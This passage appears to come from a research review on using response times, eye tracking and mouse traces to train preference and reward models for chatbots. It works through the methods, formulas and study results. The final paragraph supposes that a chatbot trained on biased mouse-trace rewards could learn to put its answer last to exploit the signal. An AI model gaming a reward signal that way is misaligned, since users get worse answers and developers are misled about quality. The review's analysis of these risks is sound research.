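| Laboratory eye tracker | 0.5 to 0.9 degrees | 60 to 430 in the studies here | People must come to the equipment |
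| Webcam | 1.4 to 4 degrees | About 14 with WebGazer, a free tool | Many people fail calibration |
| Mouse over blurred text | Exact for the visible text, but only a proxy for gaze | One record per cursor movement between characters | Reading is slower and less natural |

Even laboratory eye trackers have trouble assigning each fixation to the right word, partly because recorded positions drift up or down over a session. He et al. used an 80-pixel font, about two centimetres on their screen, so that small errors would matter less. Everything also had to fit on one screen without scrolling, which helps explain why their texts averaged only 65 words, compared with 356 words per item for the prompts and responses in PreferRead.

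The quality of webcam eye tracking varies widely. In *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023) recorded people simultaneously with a webcam system and a leading laboratory tracker, the EyeLink 1000. The webcam's error was 1.4 degrees, about half a degree more than the laboratory tracker's. *EasyEyes* reports an error of up to 4 degrees for WebGazer, or about four centimetres, which could cover several words on several lines. WebGazer also takes only 14 measurements a second, so it records a quarter-second fixation just three or four times. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* describes a comparison in which WebGazer found the same broad differences between groups as a laboratory tracker, but with a delay of 500 to 800 milliseconds.

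Webcam eye-tracking studies can lose many participants to failed calibration. *The validation of online webcam-based eye-tracking* cites two online studies that excluded 73% and 61% of their participants, mostly for failing the initial calibration. At those rates, a researcher would have to recruit about 370 or 260 people to keep 100. The people who remain might also differ from those excluded, for example in having better cameras or lighting.

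Mouse tracking avoids calibration. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) introduced the blurred-text method that de Langis and colleagues adapted. According to *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), reading times from this method correlate strongly with those from eye tracking. But most of that validation used only a sentence or two at a time, and annotators read much longer texts. Readers who rest their hand can also leave the cursor on a word after their attention has moved on, and they can't glance ahead at blurred text as they normally would.

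The two preference studies paid participants similar amounts per judgement. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs of responses, or about 30 cents per judgement. Papadopoulos and colleagues paid $20 for 60 pairs of images, or about 33 cents per judgement, although each image judgement took only 11 seconds on average. Laboratory testing costs more because it requires equipment, a room and staff, and because only one person can be tested at a time.

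The right instrument therefore depends on the signal. Measuring word-by-word reading times requires a good eye tracker or a mouse. Counting switches between two options requires only a rough idea of where someone is looking, so a webcam may be enough if the options appear side by side and far enough apart. Switching is the gaze signal most consistently linked to doubt, but GREAT and OASST-ETC could not record it during reading because people read the two responses one after the other.

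## Response time as a measure of how strong a preference is

People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, had 42 students and 164 online workers choose between pairs of items, such as mathematicians or films. The students took about two seconds to choose between Carl Gauss and Guillaume de l'Hôpital, and 89% of them chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59% to 41%. If this pattern is regular enough, a developer can use the label to tell which option a person prefers and the response time to estimate how strongly they prefer it.

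### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists usually describe such decisions with the *drift-diffusion model*. It represents a person's evidence as a point that starts at zero and moves up and down at random while drifting towards the option the person likes better. The drift, m, is the difference in utility between the options, or how much better one is for that person. The random part has a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person chooses the better option if the point reaches +a first, and the worse one if it reaches −a first. A more cautious person has a higher threshold a and waits for more evidence.

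Code the choice as +1 for the better option and −1 for the worse. On average the point moves m units per unit of time, so its average final position is m times the mean decision time. But the final position is always +a or −a, so its average is also a times the mean choice. Setting the two equal gives

mean choice / mean time = m / a

The chance p of choosing the better option follows from another average. As the point moves, exp(−2m × position) keeps the same average value, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. It equals 1 at the start, so

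p · e^(−2am) + (1 − p) · e^(2am) = 1

Solving for p, and then using the first result to find the time, gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2am))

mean choice = 2p − 1 = tanh(am)

mean time = (a/m) · tanh(am), or a² when m = 0

The formula for p is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score difference of 2am, so a developer who discards the times has the standard model of preference data. Choices depend only on the product of a and m. A hasty person with a strong preference and a cautious person with a weak one can therefore make the same choices but take different amounts of time.

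With a threshold of 1, the model gives these values, with time in the model's own units:

| Drift m | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

A developer would find it hard to tell a drift of 2 from a drift of 3 using choices alone. In 100 judgements of each pair, the developer should expect about two choices of the worse option at m = 2 and probably none at m = 3, and chance could easily produce that difference. The mean response times would differ by about four standard errors. The developer would need roughly 14 times as many judgements to separate the two pairs as clearly without response times.

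A single response time is much less useful. At m = 2, decision times have a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so a quick answer can easily come from a weak preference. Every method that learns from response times therefore has to pool many judgements.

The drift also reflects the quality difference a person perceives, which may not be the true one. An annotator who misses a subtle error in a fluent response may choose that response quickly, and the model would then estimate a strong preference. If the drift corresponds to Xing's product βΔ, the part of a quality difference that raters notice, then response time is no better than votes at distinguishing a pair close in quality from a pair whose difference raters miss.

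### Learning from the ratio

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this result to *linear bandits*, problems in which a program chooses which questions to ask a person and has to find the best option within a limited time. "Linear" means that an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features. For each question, the method divides the mean choice by the mean time, then fits the feature weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. The fitted weights are the true ones divided by a, so they rank the options in the same order.

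The motivating example is a shopper who skips nearly every product an online shop recommends. Because the choices are almost all the same, they give little information about which products the shopper nearly bought. Slower skips suggest closer calls. A program that doesn't use response times could try to ask only about close calls, but it can't identify them in advance. Close calls also take longer to answer, so they use more of the time budget.

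For their main tests, Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. Using response times along with choices consistently reduced the chance of recommending the wrong option. But because the simulated answers followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, these tests can't show whether real answers follow it closely enough for the method to work.

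The method also needs several answers to the same question, whereas preference datasets often have one verdict per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to such data and to neural reward models. They train one model to predict the mean time t for a pair from its contents, and another to predict the difference in reward r. With a threshold of 1, r times t should equal the mean choice, so an obvious training rule is to minimise

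(choice − r · t)²

This rule passes errors in the predicted time straight on to the reward. If t is 25% too long, r comes out 20% too small. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with a rough estimate r₀, which they can learn from choices alone, and minimise

(choice − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²

where T is the recorded time. Suppose the true r is 2, the rough estimate is 1.5 and the predicted time is 25% too long. The simple rule gives 1.6. Under the corrected rule, the recorded times are shorter than predicted on average, and the extra term uses this gap to raise the estimate to 1.9. The remaining error of 0.1 is the error in r₀ (0.5) multiplied by the 20% error that the wrong time would have caused. The final estimate is therefore good if either starting estimate is good.

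For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues proved that the variance of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their estimates, which also use response times, grows only polynomially. All their experiments used simulated choices and response times. One experiment used real images and prompts from the text-to-image dataset Pick-a-Pic, but they treated an existing scoring model's outputs as the true preferences and generated the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model.

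Response times helped more in estimating how much better an option was than in estimating which option was better. In a simulation with a threshold of 2.5, the corrected rule halved the mean squared error in the rewards, from 20.2 to 10.1. Regret, the value lost by picking the wrong option, fell by only 18%, from 0.376 to 0.309, and the simple rule did nearly as well at 0.317. The size of a reward still matters when training a chatbot, because reinforcement learning can trade a large gain on one prompt against a small loss on another.

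### Ranking times from real annotators

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the times, which requires much weaker assumptions. They assume that when one annotator judges texts of similar length, faster verdicts usually reflect stronger preferences. Suppose an annotator takes 20 seconds over one pair of responses and 50 seconds over another. The reward model predicts a score gap in favour of the chosen response for each pair, s₁ for the fast one and s₂ for the slow one. Training maximises

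[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] · [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)]

The product is larger when both gaps are positive, as the annotator's choices imply, and when s₁ is larger than s₂. A judgement that can't be compared with another contributes only a Bradley-Terry factor, like the second one here, so a developer can combine judgements with and without response times.

In simulations where groups of annotators worked at different speeds, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone. When the drift-diffusion model generated the answers, accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%. Ranking all the response times together, without allowing for the groups' different speeds, reduced accuracy to 69.9%, well below that of the choice-only model.

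Kaufmann and colleagues then used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses. They trained reward models on 30 splits of the data and scored them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Basis for ranking preferences by strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
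| The annotator's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |

Adding real response times lowered the score by 5.4 points, about as much as adding a random order did. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, adding times raised accuracy from 70.9% for choices alone to 72.4%, but this gain was probably a side effect of the training method. Adding a random order gave 72.2%, and a choice-only model that stopped training one pass through the data earlier reached 74.2%.

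The recorded times were unusually poor measures of how long the decision took, because each covered a whole form on which annotators also rated the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons for their preference. The result is therefore weak evidence against response time in general, but it does show that total times from an existing annotation log may be useless. Asking annotators how strong their preference was worked better than timing them, although the gain of 0.6 points over choices alone could be due to chance.

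### Averaging over people who differ

The methods above treat annotators as if they shared one set of preferences. When annotators disagree, even an unlimited number of choices can give the wrong average preference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A with a drift of 1, 30% prefer response B with a drift of 3, and all have a threshold of 1. The average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. But A wins 62% of the votes, and a Bradley-Terry model would fit those votes with a drift of +0.24, as if everyone mildly preferred A.

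The times contain the missing information, because B's supporters take 0.33 units on average and A's take 0.76. But simply dividing the overall mean choice by the overall mean time gives +0.37, which is even further from the truth. This ratio in effect weights people by how long they take, and people with weak preferences take longest.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) derived a way to weight votes by response time, T. Each vote counts as +w(T) for one option or −w(T) for the other, where w is the only smooth function that makes these values average to the true drift for every possible drift. With a threshold of 1, w(T) is close to 1/T − 1 for fast answers and falls towards zero for slow ones. An answer after 0.25 units counts as 3, one after 0.5 counts as 1, and one after 1 counts as 0.16. They proved that the average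 converges on the population's average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. The method also estimates the threshold from the data, but it relies on the fastest answers, which become rarer as the threshold rises.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real choices and response times from 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They summarised each person's preferences with two weights, one for money and one for delay, and used the average of the 98 people's weights as the target. They estimated these weights from choices alone, so the target was not built to favour response times. With 5,000 anonymous judgements, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, an angular error of about 3.6 degrees. The estimate from choices alone had a similarity of 0.993 to 0.994,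 an error of about 6.5 degrees. The improvement was modest because the choice-only estimate was already close to the target.

The average is also not the only reasonable target. In the example with responses A and B, a developer who believes in majority rule would want A to win. Choosing B means accepting that stronger preferences should count for more and that response speed can measure strength on the same scale for different people.

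Some developers want to predict a particular group's judgements instead of averaging everyone's. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied models that do this from a few judgements by a new type of annotator, without retraining. They proved that a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, can fail at this when it is given only choices. The mean choice is an S-shaped function of preference strength, and the network's fixed linear operation cannot undo the curve. Dividing the mean choice by the mean response time removes the curve. The choices still contain the information, since ordinary logistic regression would recover the preferences of one type of annotator from enough of their choices.

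Response times also helped larger networks, though not in every test. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated data. Adding response times raised its accuracy on unfamiliar types of annotator from 69.4% to 87.5% but lowered it on familiar types from 92.5% to 90.5%. They also used real data from 42 people who chose between gambles, each of which would give them one of two foods at random. After 16 example judgements, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% on a new group of people and from 67.5% to 71.0% on familiar people. The theory assumes that several annotators with the same preferences answer the same questions, so a developer would first have to know which annotators are alike.

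### What else affects response time

Real response times helped when people chose between sums of money or foods, but not when crowdworkers compared chatbot responses. One obvious difference is that comparing chatbot responses takes more reading. At about a third of a second per word, roughly the speed of de Langis's annotators, a 356-word item takes two minutes to read in full. An extra 20 words would add more than six seconds, while the easy and hard decisions in Wang and Zaman's polls differed by only 2.5 seconds.

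Kaufmann and colleagues tried to account for text length by comparing times only within eight groups of similar length, which evidently wasn't enough for MultiPref. Echenique and colleagues suggest adding text length as a feature that affects the drift. But in their model a feature shifts the drift in a fixed direction, so length would push people towards one response instead of slowing them down whichever one they prefer. A developer could instead start the clock once annotators report having read both responses, but that would miss decisions they make while reading.

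Part of every response time is spent on things other than deciding, such as taking in the options and pressing a key. If this delay is constant and isn't subtracted, it makes all preferences look weaker and the differences between them look smaller. For example, with a delay of 0.12 units, the ratio underestimates drifts of 2 and 3 as about 1.6 and 2.2. The preferences stay in the same order, which may explain why Li and colleagues found almost no loss in picking the best option when they used total response times.

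Recovering the actual sizes is harder. Sawarni and colleagues state that a small mistake about the delay has only a second-order effect on their corrected rule, but their formulas don't seem to support this. The correction compares recorded times with predicted ones, and a wrong delay shifts both by the same amount. In the example with a true reward difference of 2, a delay mistake of 0.12 would bring the estimate back to about 1.6. Ignoring even a small fixed delay is worse for the method of Echenique and colleagues, because the estimated threshold then grows without limit as data accumulate. Their version that also estimates the delay requires it to be the same for every person and item.

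Differences in caution cause a deeper problem because the ratio measures drift divided by threshold (m/a), not drift alone (m). Someone with a drift of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 has the same ratio as someone with a drift of 2 and a threshold of 1. The polls by Wang and Zaman suggest that such differences are common. The online workers, who were unsupervised, answered in 2.11 seconds on average, compared with 3.18 for the supervised students. They also chose more randomly, picking the less popular item in a pair 30% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the students. These choices suggest that the workers answered faster because they took less care, although speed alone would indicate that they had stronger preferences.

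Wang and Zaman address this by estimating an engagement level for each person, which affects both how random the person's choices are and how long they take. Their model fitted the data better than standard choice models, but it requires many answers from each identifiable person. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing response times only within each annotator. Sawarni and colleagues can learn rewards without knowing the threshold, as long as everyone shares it. Echenique and colleagues also assume a shared threshold and leave full treatment of differing thresholds to future work. Their method could wrongly favour response B if the 30% who preferred it were merely hasty, because it would overstate how much those people cared.

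Caution can also change within one person. A tired annotator who hurries near the end of a shift will seem to have stronger preferences than before. None of these studies tested a correction for fatigue on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest comparing times only within a single labelling session, but for MultiPref they grouped times only by annotator and text length.

Distraction can make answers either too slow or too fast. Long pauses are fairly easy to handle. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times. Ranking the times also works, because an answer delayed by a ten-minute phone call then counts the same as any other slowest answer. Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to detect and remove inattentive answers, but response times would then no longer be cheap to collect.

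Careless fast answers are more dangerous, particularly under Echenique and colleagues' weighting. With a threshold of 1, a click after 0.05 units counts 19 times as much as a decision after 0.5. Random clicks only add noise because they cancel out on average, but a habit of clicking the first response would bias the result. Screening may not remove the problem. Wang and Zaman excluded anyone who failed a set of simple number comparisons, and dropped a person's answers to any poll if that person could not name all its items, yet the remaining workers chose faster and more randomly than the students. The bias could grow if annotators learned that quick answers carry more weight.

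## Gaze and mouse traces in reward models and preference training

In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) proposed using eye-tracking data to build preference data for DPO, for the single task of getting a language model to write text with a chosen sentiment. Four later projects have used traces in preference training in other ways, two with synthetic gaze and two with traces from real readers.

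### Synthetic gaze as an input

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used synthetic gaze to avoid the expense and privacy concerns of recording readers. This let them train their reward model, GazeReward, on two public preference datasets. In OASST1, volunteers wrote and ranked responses, and the researchers paired the two most distinct responses to each prompt, which gave 6,567 pairs for training and 416 for testing. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response separately, and the researchers treated the response with the higher helpfulness score as preferred, which gave 5,938 pairs for training and 364 for testing.

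The experiments used reward models trained from three base models and varied the gaze predictor, the reading measures, and whether the gaze vectors were added to the text or placed before it. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs, with the range across gaze versions (six for each Llama model and three for Mistral).

| Base model | OASST1, no gaze | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, no gaze | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
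|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |

All 30 gaze versions beat their baselines, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best one. Averaged over versions, the gain is 3.3 to 4.3 percentage points on OASST1 and 3.3 to 6.3 on HelpSteer2. The gains of over 10% mentioned in the paper's introduction are relative, so going from 53.3% to 62.4% counts as a 17% improvement. The test sets are small. With 416 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and repeating the training doesn't reduce it because every run uses the same test pairs.

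The baselines were weak. On HelpSteer2 they were right 53% to 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also used RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, to test the models trained on OASST1. The three baselines scored 46.9%, 50.9% and 41.2%, and the best gaze versions scored 58.4%, 58.5% and 60.5%. The largest gain was for Mistral, whose baseline scored below chance, so almost anything that steadied its training might have helped.

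None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, replaced the gaze values with random, shuffled or constant ones. The network that converts gaze into vectors has only 0.53 million parameters, against 7 or 8 billion in the base model, so its size alone is unlikely to explain any improvement. But the network could help in other ways. It randomly sets some of its values to zero during training, and such noise often reduces overfitting on small datasets. When the gaze vectors come before the text, they also give the model advance information about the text's length.

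The gaze values also carry some information about layout. Language models split text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. One of the two predictors gives a reading time only to the first token of each word. The researchers set the values for all other tokens to zero, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so the pattern of zeros shows where words begin and where turns change. A good control would keep the zeros in place and shuffle only the other values.

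GazeReward's gains may come from RoBERTa, the language model inside one of its two gaze predictors. The HelpSteer2 results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because both Llama models scored best there with the other predictor, which is much smaller (17.5 million parameters against 125 million) and supplies only total reading time. Synthetic gaze is computed from the text, so any improvement can't reflect what the annotators noticed. It is still unknown whether the gains reflect general knowledge about reading or just a helpful side effect of the method.

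### Dividing a reward among words

Accuracy on test pairs doesn't show whether a reward model will train a better chatbot, so Galliamov and colleagues rebuilt one version of GazeReward and used it in reinforcement learning. They mainly used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training chatbots on reward-model scores.

They also tested GazeDistrib, their method of dividing a response's reward among its tokens by predicted reading time. It leaves the reward model unchanged and uses this formula:

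rᵢ = R · e^(tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ)

R is the reward for the whole response, tᵢ is the predicted total reading time of token i, and rᵢ is the part of R assigned to token i. The fraction is a *softmax*, which turns any list of numbers into shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a response has three tokens, "Add", "the" and "marinade", with predicted times of 2, 1 and 3, and earns a reward of 2. The exponentials of the times are 7.4, 2.7 and 20.1, so the shares are 24%, 9% and 67%, and the tokens receive 0.49, 0.18 and 1.33. If the reward had been −2, "marinade" would have received −1.33, whether or not it made the response bad. The predictor estimates how long people look at each word, not how much the word contributed to the response's quality.

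The split also depends on the scale of the predicted times. Doubling all three would give "marinade" 87% of the reward, while dividing them by ten would make the three shares nearly equal.

Galliamov and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, running each method three times. The LLaMA model converged after about 41 steps with the ordinary reward model, 28 with the gaze reward model and 22 with GazeDistrib. The Mistral model took 53, 29 and 31 steps. The two gaze-based methods therefore converged about 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the ordinary reward model. With GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the speed-up was about 1.3 times.

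Using gaze in training hardly changed final quality. The researchers scored each trained model with a separate reward model that none of the training runs had used. LLaMA improved by 1.09 points without gaze, 1.19 with the gaze reward model and 1.22 with GazeDistrib. Mistral improved by 1.21, 1.10 and 1.16 points respectively. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. The separate reward model agrees with human preferences on only 69% of pairs in one dataset, and the researchers didn't ask people to judge the outputs.

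Faster convergence saves computing, because the gaze predictors are tiny compared with the models they help to train. But the chatbot learns from the same preference data and ends up about equally good, so faster convergence doesn't reduce the number of human judgements needed. The result is therefore weak evidence that traces improve supervision.

It is also unclear how much of the speed-up is due to gaze. The whole reward is usually given at the end of the response, so dividing it among the words in any way provides earlier and more detailed feedback. Galliamov and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues (2024), who sped up convergence without human attention data by dividing the reward according to the reward model's own attention.

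*Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* didn't include this method, an equal split, or a fixed weight for each part of speech in its comparison. The predictor's weights aren't obviously better than such simple rules. On average, it scores punctuation marks at 0.13, almost the same as adjectives (0.14) and more than three times as high as pronouns (0.04).

### Recorded gaze in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to divide, so gaze has to be added another way. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) added an auxiliary loss to DPO, using recorded gaze. The task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. There is good reason to expect gaze to help with this, because it can distinguish between errors that share the label "ungrammatical". In earlier reading experiments, serious errors disrupted reading at once and often sent the eyes back to earlier words, while milder ones caused smaller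 and later delays.

The gaze came from 38 people and 153 pairs of sentences, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Each person read only one version from each pair, which gave 5,814 readings. The researchers trained Mistral 7B to pick the grammatical sentence by minimising

loss = DPO loss + α · cos(h₁, h₀) · ‖g₁ − g₀‖

h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. g₁ and g₀ are lists of the same reading measures, about 30 in each, for someone who read the grammatical version and someone who read the ungrammatical one. ‖g₁ − g₀‖ is the distance between the two lists, and α is a small weight. The researchers drew 20 random combinations of readers for each pair of sentences.

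With α = 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9, a gaze distance of 2 adds 0.18 to the loss, and a distance of 6 adds 0.54. Training can't change the recorded gaze, so the model can reduce this term only by making its two representations less alike. A larger gaze distance therefore makes the loss push them apart more strongly. The distance has no direction, so it doesn't show which sentence people struggled with, and that information still has to come from the label.

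Bondar and colleagues tested the models on other sentences from the same collection, CoLA, without gaze data. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The scores below are averages over three training runs, except for the original model's.

| Training | Sentences similar to the training set | Sentences unlike the training set |
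|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| DPO with labels only | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| DPO with the cosine term but no gaze | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| DPO with gaze from individual readers | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| The same, with counts of eye movements but no durations | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| DPO with gaze averaged over readers | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| DPO with averaged counts only | 0.472 | 0.436 |
| The same, plus 30 pairs with synthetic gaze | 0.471 | 0.446 |

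Training on the 153 labels alone made the model slightly worse than no training, probably because it overfitted. With gaze from individual readers, it beat the original model by 0.074 on unfamiliar sentences, and its accuracy there rose from 72.9% to 79.3%. The fairest comparison is with the version that kept the cosine term but dropped the gaze, because it isolates the effect of pushing the representations apart. That version scored 0.452 on unfamiliar sentences, against 0.502 with gaze. Scores varied by less than 0.01 between training runs in both cases, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

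But removing the gaze data eliminated the differences between sentence pairs and probably also changed the average strength of the push. If the researchers had put all 30 measures on a common scale, two random readers would typically be about 8 units apart, even if they had read the same sentence. The version with gaze would then push about eight times as hard as the version without it. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving every pair the average gaze distance or by shuffling the distances among pairs, but Bondar and colleagues did neither.

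The results with averaged gaze add to this doubt. Averaging over readers removes most individual differences, so it should measure more cleanly how much an error disrupts reading. Yet the score on unfamiliar sentences fell to 0.455, almost the same as without gaze. Averaging also shortens the distances, so a weaker effect on training could explain the fall. However, the averaged version also had one gaze comparison per pair instead of 20, and on familiar sentences it still scored higher than the version without gaze (0.490 against 0.471).

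The researchers trained a predictor of eye movements on the same readers and used it to generate the synthetic gaze for 30 additional sentence pairs. The resulting model scored far below the best one, mostly because it also used averaged gaze and left out durations. Compared with an otherwise identical model trained without the extra pairs, it scored practically the same on familiar sentences and 0.010 higher on unfamiliar ones. That small gain could have come from the added labels rather than the synthetic gaze, because the extra pairs increased the labelled data by a fifth.

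A clean comparison of real and synthetic gaze would use both for the same items. In *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*, Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis propose such a comparison for models that handle both images and text. They plan to record eye movements as annotators choose between responses, then compare training on this gaze with training on predicted gaze.

Another problem with the grammar experiment is the time it took. A person who reads a sentence can usually also say whether it is grammatical, so the time spent on 5,814 readings might have produced thousands of labels for new sentences. Bondar and colleagues argue that their method suits settings with little data, which is plausible where items are scarce. But sentences aren't scarce, and CoLA already had labels for all the sentences they used for testing.

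### Mouse and webcam traces from chatbot users

Sentences with grammatical errors are much simpler than chatbot responses. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected traces in a more realistic setting. They point out that only 1% to 3% of chatbot users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, while almost everyone moves a mouse. Search engines and recommendation systems have long learned from incidental behaviour, mainly clicks, but chatbot users seldom have anything to click on.

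The IFLLM dataset comes from 59 online workers. Each worker chose a topic from Wikipedia and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. In 695 comparisons, they saw responses from two of four well-known models side by side and marked which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and a gaze estimate from WebGazer, a free webcam tool. The researchers required a calibration accuracy of at least 70% and excluded 24 other workers for poor data or careless summaries of their conversations.

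The mouse followed the eyes closely only when a response was long, because long responses didn't fit in their boxes and workers had to move the mouse over the box to scroll. With short responses, they could leave the cursor anywhere. Layout also affected reading, since workers read the left response faster than the right one and looked at different parts of each.

Chang and colleagues summarised each trace in features such as how far the worker got through each response, how long they spent on it, and where they were at different times. They then trained a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which response the worker preferred. The forest was more likely to predict that a worker preferred a response if they got further through it, because people tend to finish responses they like.

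In a second experiment, they trained eight small language models with DPO, using the predictions in place of the workers' labels. GPT-4.1 mini compared each model's answers to 300 questions before and after DPO, scoring them from 1 to 10.

| Source of preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |
| Language model, text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
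| Language model, text and traces | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Random forest, webcam gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest, mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest, mouse and webcam gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The reported gain in accuracy, from 55% to 64%, is probably overstated. The researchers tested the forest by *cross-validation*, training it on four fifths of the comparisons, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had been the test set. But they had first chosen the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the test answers, so features that matched those answers by luck were more likely to be chosen. With all the features, accuracy was 60.7%.

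Part of the difference also comes from changing the type of model. The text-only result is from ModernBERT, a small language model that had only about 550 comparisons to learn from. Adding the selected trace features raised ModernBERT's accuracy by 3.5 points, about the same as the standard error of the text-only result. A forest trained only on simple text features such as length would have shown what the traces added, but the researchers didn't report one.

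Another weakness of the mouse data is that workers also used the mouse to answer the rating and preference questions, which were directly below the responses. Some features excluded the periods when the researchers estimated that a worker was answering or typing, but others covered the whole session. Among the features that tracked position over time, feature selection kept mostly those from the beginning and the end. Movements at the end may partly reflect workers going to record a decision, much as gaze drifts to a chosen image just before the key press. Chatbot users who never rate responses would not produce that part of the signal.

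#### Why predicted preferences beat real ones

Oddly, DPO produced better models when trained on predictions that matched the workers' choices only 63% of the time than when trained on the choices themselves. If the aim was to satisfy these workers, their own choices should have been the better training labels.

Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. The forest gives a probability with each prediction, and they used a variant of DPO that puts more emphasis on confident predictions. The workers' choices came without probabilities, so they trained on those with ordinary DPO. The comparison therefore varies both the source of the preferences and the training method. A more informative test would keep the workers' choices and use the mouse traces only to estimate how confident each choice was. That would also be closer to the usual case, in which traces add to a label instead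 of replacing it.

The choice of judge may matter too. Without training on the task, two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, predicted the workers' choices with only 53% and 55% accuracy. If GPT-4.1 mini is similar, its scores are a poor measure of what these workers wanted, and a method could score well without matching their preferences.

Adding webcam gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain from 0.35 to 0.19. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gain hardly changed for short responses but fell from 0.39 to 0.13 for medium ones and from 0.43 to 0.23 for long ones. Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest fitted noise in the gaze data, which is plausible given WebGazer's large errors. Yet adding gaze slightly raised the forest's accuracy. Their feature selection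 could explain this conflict, because noisy gaze features would be especially likely to match some test answers by chance.

Mouse data had a fairly consistent advantage. All eight models improved after DPO on the mouse-based predictions, and six improved more than they did with the text-based ones. Their answers were about 11% shorter than before DPO, so the gains didn't come from longer answers, which automatic judges often score higher.

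The human evaluation was much smaller and left out the most successful method, training on mouse traces alone. Two online workers rated each response to 30 questions from one of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B. They rated its answers 0.38 points higher after training on mouse and gaze traces together, but no higher after training on text-based predictions.

The human ranking supports the use of traces but raises doubts about the automatic judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which gave the two methods the same average gain on those 30 questions. Over all 300 questions, it scored this model's gain as 0.54 with text and 0.38 with traces, the opposite of the human ranking.

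#### Traces in place of labels

Even a weak prediction of users' preferences could be valuable if it costs nothing, because so few users give feedback. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two fairly evenly matched responses users prefer on average. If each predicted vote is right with probability p and the errors are random, about 1/(2p − 1)² predicted votes are as informative as one real vote. That is about 13 predicted votes at 64% accuracy and 21 at 61%. If 2% of users give feedback, there are 49 who don't for each one who does, and the traces of those 49 could be worth between two and four additional real votes.

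This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the forest works as well on ordinary users as on paid workers who knew about the recording. It also requires real users to read each response. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model can't score a new response without traces, so a developer would have to collect more traces after every round of training.

The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are random. If the forest counts scrolling to the end as a sign of approval, it will misclassify every user who scrolls down looking for an answer they can't find. Adding more users would not correct this error, and a chatbot trained on such traces could learn to put the answer last.

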